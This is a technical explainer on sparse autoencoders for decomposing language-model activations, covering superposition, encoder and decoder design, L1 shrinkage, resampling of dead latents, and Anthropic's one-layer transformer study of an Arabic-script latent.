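# Sparse autoencoders for language model activations: overcomplete dictionaries, encoders and decoders

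## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger neural network as a sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Researchers use it mainly on language models for interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes by examining its internals as well as its outputs. At any moment, a language model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which are usually hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder replaces them with a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. A person can say what many of the nonzero entries stand for.

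### The activation vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update these vectors through a stack of layers, one layer at a time. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. We write this vector as $x$ and its dimension, the number of entries it has, as $d$.

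There are several places in a layer where one can read off such a vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a transformer layer as two additions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Each of the layer's two parts computes an update from $h$ and adds it to $h$. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the feed-forward part, works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons.

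The activation vector $x$ can come from the residual stream, the MLP, or the attention output. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes a method that works at any of the three. An autoencoder normally covers one of these sites in one layer. In a variant from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), the input is the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of a conversation.

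### Why directions and not neurons

An activation vector is often hard to interpret one entry at a time because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A high value on that neuron doesn't show which of the four is present. Other neurons are easier to interpret, such as those in image-recognition networks that respond to curves and little else.

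There is no reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to mean anything. One could multiply the residual stream by any invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that read from it, and get a model with identical behaviour but different entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a non-privileged basis. MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. This alignment is not guaranteed, as the citation-and-Korean neuron shows.

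A direction is a unit vector in the $d$-dimensional space, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far $x$ extends in that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the unit vector has a single non-zero entry. The classic evidence that directions carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to whole words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues generalise from such findings. In their picture, each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

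Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotation alone can produce polysemantic neurons. If two features each lie along one neuron's axis, turning both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. No information is lost, and turning the axes back restores one feature per neuron, so $d$ directions are enough in this case. The problem is harder when there are more features than dimensions, because no rotation can then give each feature its own axis.

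### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis holds that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$, and a network could use those.

The price is interference. Suppose $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength. Reading along direction $j$ gives

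$$d_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \, (d_j \cdot d_i),$$

which is the right answer plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $d_j$. If features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, few of those terms are non-zero at any one time, and a nonlinear function can remove small ones.

Shi and colleagues work this out in the smallest possible case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, recovers the two features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both features are on, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. With $p = 0.05$, that happens once in 400 inputs and leaves about 5% of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear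 readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a tiny ReLU network to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a pentagon. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, because polysemantic neurons can also have other causes.

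If the hypothesis is right, recovering the features requires a list of more than $d$ directions. Such a list is called a dictionary, and it is overcomplete when it has more directions than dimensions. Writing a vector of length $d$ as a weighted sum of $m$ directions, with $m$ greater than $d$, means solving $d$ equations in $m$ unknowns, which in general have infinitely many solutions. Bricken and colleagues describe the task as inverting "a very rectangular matrix", which is possible only because the solution is required to be sparse, meaning that it has few non-zero entries.

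### The encoder and the decoder

A sparse autoencoder approximates the activation vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, the $d_i$ are the $m$ directions of the dictionary, and the $z_i$ are non-negative numbers that depend on the input. The hidden units of the autoencoder are called latents, and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the autoencoder has found and what the language model represents. The ratio $m/d$ is the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues mostly analysed an autoencoder with 4,096 latents for activation vectors of 512 entries, an expansion factor of 8.

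The encoder computes the latent activations, and the decoder turns them back into an activation vector:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form with ReLU as their baseline.

| Symbol | Shape | What it is |
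|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $d$ | the activation vector |
| $b_{\text{pre}}$ | $d$ | the bias that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back |
| $W_{\text{enc}}$ | $m \times d$ | the encoder matrix; row $i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ |
| $b_{\text{enc}}$ | $m$ | the encoder bias, one number per latent |
| $\sigma$ | | the activation function, for example ReLU |
| $z$ | $m$ | the latent activations |
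| $W_{\text{dec}}$ | $d \times m$ | the decoder matrix; column $i$ is the dictionary direction $d_i$ |
| $\hat{x}$ | $d$ | the reconstruction |

For the 4,096-latent autoencoder this comes to about 4.2 million numbers, nearly all of them in the two matrices.

The encoder subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation vector, takes the dot product of the result with each of the $m$ rows of its weight matrix, and adds the matching entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one number per latent, called the pre-activation. The activation function $\sigma$, which is the only nonlinear step, then sets most of the pre-activations to zero and passes the rest on. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by its latent's dictionary direction, sums the results, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back.

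The dictionary only has to represent the difference between $x$ and the fixed vector $b_{\text{pre}}$. Without $b_{\text{pre}}$, some latents would have to be active all the time to represent what all activation vectors have in common. $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets a separate threshold for each latent. With ReLU, latent $i$ is active only if the dot product of its encoder row with $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ exceeds $-b_{\text{enc},i}$, so a more negative bias raises the threshold.

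Sparse autoencoders differ in which biases they use. Barez and colleagues' encoder has no input bias, while *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses separate input and output biases. An encoder without an input bias can still compute the same function, because $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ equals $W_{\text{enc}}x$ plus a constant vector, which a different $b_{\text{enc}}$ can supply, but no other bias can replace the output bias in this way.

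Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as $z$ becomes less sparse. $S$ is often the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, which also makes them too small. Other versions set $\lambda$ to zero and use the activation function to enforce sparsity directly. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The loss does not depend on what the language model later does with $x$, so researchers can use that behaviour as an independent check on the directions they find.

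### What stops it from copying

Peng and colleagues explain that ordinary autoencoders are classically used for compression, with $m$ much smaller than $d$. The network must represent the input with fewer numbers, so it can reproduce the input only by exploiting regularities in the data. When $m$ is larger than $d$, that constraint is gone, and the network can reach zero error without learning anything unless sparsity is also required.

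One such solution uses only the first $d$ latents and gives all the others zero weights. The encoder and decoder matrices are the identity on those $d$ latents, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is zero, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is negative enough that every entry of $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ is positive. ReLU then changes nothing, the decoder adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back, and $\hat{x} = x$ exactly. The latents are the original neurons shifted by a constant, so polysemantic neurons remain polysemantic. Any invertible matrix could replace the identity in the encoder, with its inverse in the decoder and a suitable $b_{\text{pre}}$, so low reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer one set of directions to another.

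All these copies turn on $d$ latents for every input, so sparsity rules them out. Suppose only 20 of 4,096 latents may be on, for vectors of 512 entries. Any 20 directions span at most a 20-dimensional subspace, so the error will be small only if the activation vectors lie near such subspaces, with the same directions recurring in different combinations. To keep the error small, the dictionary then has to reflect something about the data.

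Limiting the number of active latents protects less well against uninformative solutions at two extremes. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches $d$. They also note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, by keeping a separate latent for each possible vector, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

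### Three directions in a plane

Two dimensions are enough to see how the encoder goes right and wrong. Take $d = 2$ and $m = 3$, with three unit directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two of them is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, so that each latent's encoder direction equals its dictionary direction, and the autoencoder uses ReLU and has no biases. The pre-activation of latent $i$ is then $d_i \cdot x$.

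When $x = 2d_1$, only the first feature is present, at strength 2, and the pre-activations are $(2, -1, -1)$. ReLU sets the two negative values, which are pure interference, to zero, leaving $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is $2d_1$, with no error. Shi and colleagues note that recovery in this arrangement is exact at any strength as long as only one feature is present.

If the second feature is also active, at strength 1, then $x = 2d_1 + d_2$. The first pre-activation is $2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$. The second is $-1 + 1 = 0$, because interference from the first feature exactly cancels the second feature's contribution. The third is $-1.5$. After ReLU, $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $1.5\,d_1$. This omits the second feature and understates the first, giving a squared error of 0.75, a quarter of the squared length of $x$.

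| $x$ | Pre-activations | $z$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d_1$ | $(2, -1, -1)$ | $(2, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| $2d_1 + d_2$ | $(1.5, 0, -1.5)$ | $(1.5, 0, 0)$ | 0.75 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ | 0.25 |
| $d_1 + d_2 + d_3$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

When two features have equal strength, both survive at half their proper size. The weaker of two features disappears when its strength is at most half that of the stronger one. These errors come from the encoder, which fails to find the right code in one pass. The dictionary could have rebuilt $2d_1 + d_2$ perfectly from the code $(2, 1, 0)$, but finding the best sparse code is a hard problem in general.

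In the last row, the three directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same activation vector as an input with none. The squared error is zero even though the encoder misses all three features. No encoder could recover them, because the information is not in $x$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same geometry with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (one third red, with no green or blue) has the same two coordinates as a salmon (full red, with two thirds each of green and blue). The two coordinates determine the colour only if at most two of the three primaries may be present.

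In this example all the interference is negative, so ReLU can remove it without a bias, but this isn't true in general. With five directions arranged as a pentagon, each direction has a positive dot product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours, and $x = 2d_1$ gives the pre-activations $(2,\ 0.62,\ -1.62,\ -1.62,\ 0.62)$. ReLU now lets through two latents that should be off. An encoder bias of $-0.62$ on every latent switches them off, but it also lowers the correct latent from 2 to 1.38, and the squared error rises from about 0.15 to about 0.38. So reducing one term of the loss can increase the other, even with only one feature present and a perfect dictionary.

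### How much overlap is too much

Overlap between directions does no harm while few of them are active, and in the plane "few" means one. In more dimensions the limit is higher, because the directions can lie closer to perpendicular. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a condition for an encoder like the one above that keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap (in absolute value) between any two dictionary directions, and suppose that $k$ features are active. One pass of the encoder is certain to pick out the right ones if

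$$k\mu \;\le\; \frac{\text{weakest active strength}}{2 \times \text{strongest active strength}} .$$

For three directions in a plane, $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A single active feature just satisfies the condition. For $2d_1 + d_2$, the left side is 1 and the right side is $\tfrac{1}{4}$.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote a classical lower bound on $\mu$, which in the symbols used here is $\sqrt{(m-d)/(d(m-1))}$. The bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for three directions in the plane and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. Even if a dictionary of the latter size reached this bound, the guarantee would cover only 12 active features of equal strength, and only one if the strengths differed by a factor of ten.

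These guarantees are pessimistic because they assume that all the interference adds up in the worst possible way. In practice, some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Ivanitskiy and colleagues quantify the difference for features that are either fully on or off, using a ReLU and a suitable negative bias. If recovery has to succeed for every possible combination of active features, the number that may be active grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ in their best dictionaries. If it only has to succeed for almost all random combinations, the number can be of order $d/\log m$, which is far larger when $d$ is in the thousands. In a real language model, related features presumably occur together, so the combinations may not be random.

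### Measuring the result

For a trained autoencoder the true features are unknown, so researchers fall back on indirect measures. L0 is the number of non-zero latents for one activation vector, usually as an average over many. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

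where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always answering with the mean. Gao and colleagues report the fraction on its own, as a normalised error.

Explained variance and average L0 can both look good when the decomposition is wrong. For example, a dataset built from the three directions in the plane might have one feature at strength 2 in half of its vectors, and one at strength 2 and another at strength 1 in the other half, with every choice of directions equally common. The autoencoder above would always miss the weaker feature, but its explained variance would still be 0.89. Its average L0 would be 1, which looks good because it is low, but the true average is 1.5.

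A dead latent has stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated over 10 million tokens; other papers use different thresholds. With ReLU, dead latents tend to stay dead, because a latent that outputs zero on every input does not affect the loss and so gets no training signal to change its weights. Dead latents take up memory and computing time, and make the nominal size of a dictionary misleading. According to Barez and colleagues, they can make up 10 to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey had already encountered the problem with images of handwritten digits. When they allowed only 15 active units from the start, a few units dominated early and the rest never came into use, so they began with 100 and lowered the number gradually.

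"Loss recovered" brings the language model back in. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. One runs the model on some text as usual, then again with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the chosen site, and a third time with zeros there. Loss recovered is the share of the damage done by the zeros that the reconstruction avoids:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\hat{x}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{x}} .$$

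The measure weighs errors by how much they affect the model's predictions. Its weakness is the baseline, which replaces the residual stream with zeros. This damages the model so badly that even a rather poor reconstruction scores close to 100%. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, on OpenAI's GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider the compute comparison more natural. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, found nothing satisfactory, and relied on a mix of measurements and reading through the latents by hand.

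### Where the method came from

The idea of a learned sparse code predates language models and comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained an algorithm to describe natural images using few active elements at a time. The elements it learned resembled the small, oriented patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, focused on the case where the code has more elements than the input has dimensions, so the elements must overlap.

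Methods of this kind are slow because they search for the best code for each input separately. Makhzani and Frey's 2013 autoencoder replaced the search with one matrix multiplication and a rule that keeps the $k$ largest results. They designed it for image classification and tested it on handwritten digits and pictures of toys.

Researchers applied dictionary learning to word embeddings before they applied it to transformers. An early dictionary split the vector for "apple" into parts that included fruit, dessert and, with a larger weight than either, mobile phones and IT. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a single overcomplete dictionary for all 12 layers of Google's language model BERT. They computed each vector's coefficients with an iterative algorithm instead of an encoder. One direction represented "left" in the sense of "departed".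 At layer 4, its coefficient alone separated this verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned on parts of speech. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.5 for the coefficient and 96.3 for the fine-tuned model.

Elhage and colleagues published their toy models in September 2022, which gave this line of work a clearer motive. Within months, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture responded with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which proposed a plain autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The autoencoder worked better than they had expected on artificial data, but its results on the MLP activations of a small language model looked different enough that they did not say whether they had found the model's features.

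Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and the other by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Bricken's team tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before settling on the autoencoder, partly because it could scale to the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to train on. They also worried that a stronger search algorithm might find features that the language model itself could not access. They tested the autoencoder on a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which is about the simplest language model that still has an MLP.

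## A one-layer transformer: the ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty

Bricken and colleagues analyzed a one-layer language model with a residual stream of 128 entries, which its MLP widens to 512 neurons. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, hoping that training such a small network on so much text would give cleaner representations. Using a single layer makes the results easier to check, because the MLP's output goes through only a rescaling step and a linear map to become the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Any direction in the MLP therefore affects the logits almost in proportion to how strongly it is present.

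The team had first tried to train language models without superposition. They forced the activations to be so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small example shows why. Suppose text comes in four equally common kinds, each followed by its own token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for one kind only, the model predicts that kind's token perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always gives equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. The team therefore stopped trying to change the language model and instead decomposed its activation vectors after training.

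They collected 10 billion of these vectors, 250 from each of 40 million passages, and trained on just over 8 billion of them, using each one once. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, which is not overcomplete, to 131,072, an expansion factor of 256. Most of the detailed results come from the dictionary with 4,096 latents.

### One training step

Training took a million steps. Each step used a batch of 8,192 activation vectors, shuffled so that a batch drew on many different passages.

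The input and output biases are tied, so both are the single vector $b_{\text{pre}}$. It starts at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, and training then adjusts it. On toy problems whose data had a constant offset, the autoencoder failed to find the right solution without this term. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i ,$$

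averaged over the batch. The second term is the L1 penalty. One would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but that number changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training nothing to follow. The L1 penalty has the same slope $\lambda$ for every active latent, however weak.

Adam, a standard optimiser, then changes the weights. It sets the size of each weight's step from running averages of that weight's recent gradients.

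The L1 penalty only works if the decoder columns have a fixed length. If a latent has an activation of 3 and a column of length 1, dividing its encoder row and bias by 10 lowers the activation to 0.3. If we also multiply the column by 10, the latent contributes exactly what it did before, on the same inputs, but its penalty is a tenth as large. Rescaling every latent this way could make the penalty as small as we like without making the activations any sparser. Bricken and colleagues therefore keep every column at length 1.

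The first method reset the lengths of the decoder columns after each step. This works poorly with Adam because the optimiser's running averages then include length changes that the reset has already undone. Removing the part of the gradient along each column before taking the step gave a small but real improvement in the loss.

Anthropic's team dropped the constraint in an April 2024 update, so the columns can have any length. The penalty became $\lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$, which stays the same when a latent's activation shrinks and its column grows by the same factor. They thought this was their most important change to the 2023 design.

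### What ReLU contributes

Without ReLU, the encoder and decoder would together be one linear map, and latents would almost never be exactly zero. With ReLU, a latent is zero whenever its pre-activation is zero or negative. The drawback is that the same pre-activation determines both whether the latent is on and how strongly.

Suppose four latents have the pre-activations $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ -1.0)$, and only the first latent's feature is present, at strength 3. The other three numbers are interference from overlapping directions. ReLU sets the negative one to zero but keeps the two small positive ones, so two latents are active even though their features are absent. An encoder bias of $-0.5$ on every latent removes both false positives, but it also lowers the first latent's value from 3 to 2.5.

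| Encoder | $z$ | L0 | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | $(3.0,\ 0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ | 3 | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| ReLU, bias $-0.5$ | $(2.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

I calculated the errors in the table assuming that the second and third dictionary directions are perpendicular to each other. The errors are equal only because I chose convenient numbers.

Reconstruction error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the sparser code, but the L1 penalty does. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of activations. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the loss is 3.21 for the first encoder and 2.25 for the second.

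Larger encoder weights can partly make up for the bias. Scaling the first latent's row by $\tfrac{7}{6}$ raises the pre-activation from 3 to 3.5, and the bias brings it back to 3. But the same latent's activation is then 1.25 for a feature of strength 1.5, and 6.5 for one of strength 6. Above the threshold, a ReLU latent's activation is a straight-line function of the feature's strength, so with a negative bias the two can be equal at one strength at most. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) avoids the conflict by choosing directions separately from estimating their strengths.

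### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty lowers activations even when there is no interference. Consider one latent with a unit-length direction and one feature, present at strength $a$. The best activation $z$ minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0 .$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, that point is negative and the expression rises everywhere on the allowed range, so the minimum is at zero. Together,

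$$z = \max\left(0,\ a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the best activation is 2.6, which has a loss of $0.16 + 2.08 = 2.24$, whereas the correct activation of 3 has a loss of 2.40. Longer training or a better encoder would not correct this error, because the wrong value minimizes the loss.

| True strength $a$ | Best activation $z$ for $\lambda = 0.8$ | Share lost |
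|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The formula subtracts the same amount, $\lambda/2$, from every active latent, so weaker features lose a larger fraction of their value and the weakest become zero. This is exactly a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda/2$. Applying it to each of the four pre-activations above gives $(2.6,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The subtraction removes the false positives, but it also shrinks the true value.

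Bricken and colleagues' loss averages the error over the $d$ entries, so the penalty lowers the activation of an isolated latent by $\lambda d/2$. Their main series of dictionaries used $\lambda = 0.004$ and $d = 512$, which gives a reduction of about 1.0. This is substantial, since strong activations of the latents they studied are around 5 or more.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) gives this derivation and tests for the effect in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Reconstructions of the residual stream were on average 84 to 89% as long as the original vectors in the first five layers, and over 99% as long in the last. Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder, to keep the same latents active on each input, and retrained the decoder with a scaling factor for each latent and no penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9%. The new reconstructions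 also harmed the language model's predictions less, closing 24% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Shrinkage probably does not fully explain why the reconstructions were too short. After the retraining, they were still only 92 to 98% of the proper length in the first five layers, perhaps because the encoder had missed some features entirely. The corrections were also strongly correlated with how often a feature occurs (0.79 on a logarithmic scale), although the formula implies that frequency should make no difference.

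The obvious remedy is a penalty that stops growing once a latent is clearly on. In February 2024, Anthropic's team reported trying one based on the tanh function, which is steep near zero and then levels off. For a given L0, it recovered more of the language model's loss, often by a wide margin. But the latents were much harder to interpret, and many more of them were active very often, some on over 10% of tokens. The team could not correct this problem, did not know why L1 avoids it, and put the idea aside.

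### Resampling dead latents

Because dead latents rarely recover on their own, Bricken and colleagues restarted them at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At each of these points they did the following:

1. Find every latent that has not been active in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen vectors.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these vectors with probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that a vector with twice the loss is four times as likely to come up.
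4. Scale the drawn vector to length 1 and make it the latent's dictionary direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear Adam's running averages for all the weights they have changed.

The new latent starts out pointing in a direction that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Because its encoder row is short, it is only weakly active at first and disturbs the other latents little. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge.

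In the finished dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead, meaning they were never active on 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million, and readers could hardly ever make sense of them. Such ultra-rare latents were the majority in much wider dictionaries. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. He found that more than half of the latents were very rare and that almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them were active.

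Anthropic's February 2024 update offers an explanation. Some MLP neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, so they give the encoder a nearly constant input after $b_{\text{pre}}$ is subtracted. Encoder weights with the opposite sign to this input act as an extra negative bias. If a latent has not yet learned a useful direction, training lowers its activation each time it is active, partly by changing these weights. Latents that fail in this way end up with similar encoder rows. On this account, the underlying problem is that the L1 penalty suppresses latents before they have learned to represent anything.

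The later training recipe is consistent with that account. By April 2024, the team was raising $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training, among other changes. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling.

### The Arabic script latent

One latent in the main dictionary is active on text in Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Bricken and colleagues chose to study it closely partly because it is easy to check. Arabic characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, so a short program can estimate how much more likely a piece of text is to occur in Arabic-script writing than in the dataset as a whole. This score is a proxy for the feature that doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

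Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The latter share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, lists possible reasons for the poor results for weak activations. The proxy may be wrong, since Arabic text contains spaces and punctuation that other scripts share. The language model may not identify the script reliably, which is plausible for a model this weak. Or the dictionary may be too small, in which case features without their own latent could appear as weak activity on many other latents. This activity would resemble the 0.4 and 0.3 in the four-latent example.

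Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. The correlation is not higher partly because other latents are active on some of the Arabic text. In a random sample, the latent was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those five. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, this latent is active on the second and another latent is active on the first. Larger dictionaries divide a subject like Arabic text among more, narrower latents.

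The direction is spread over many neurons. At least 27 of its 512 coefficients have a magnitude of 0.1 or more, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. In a unit vector spread evenly over all 512 neurons, each coefficient would be about 0.04. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that activate each neuron most strongly, and found a single Arabic example for one neuron and none for the others. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone studying this model neuron by neuron would have been unlikely to notice that it represents Arabic script.

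To see whether the latent was an accident of one training run, they trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and gave it a dictionary of its own. The closest latent there has a correlation of 0.91 with the first. They did the same for three other latents:

| Latent | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
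| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (data encoded as letters and digits) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 is due more to the proxy than to the latent, because the proxy also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. All four cases are hand-picked, but the agreement between models extends beyond them. Across the main dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and the closest one in the second model is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons of the two transformers.

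### Ablation and pinning

A latent could track Arabic text without the language model using its direction. To test this, Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to the MLP, computed the latent's activation $z_i$ at every token, and replaced $x$ with $x - z_i d_i$ before running the rest of the model. This ablation removes one latent's contribution and leaves everything else in the vector, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In the passages they show, the model then gave lower probability to the Arabic tokens that followed. Predictions improved only for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the latent had been more active.

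For the opposite test, they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, and fixed the latent at its highest observed value. The model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. Fixing the base64 latent in the same way produced base64 text.

Pinning a latent is a less independent check here than in a deeper model. The MLP feeds almost directly into the logits, so multiplying a latent's direction by the model's output weights shows which tokens it makes more likely. For the Arabic latent, these are Arabic characters and fragments of them, so pinning it to a large enough value was bound to produce Arabic. Ablation shows that the direction also matters at the strengths that occur in ordinary text, which the weights alone cannot show.

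### Ratings of ordinary latents

To find out whether the other latents were as clear, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the study, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The score, from 0 to 14, combined Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. Polysemantic neurons often look clear in the texts that activate them most, so Jermyn used examples from 11 equal intervals covering the whole range of activation.

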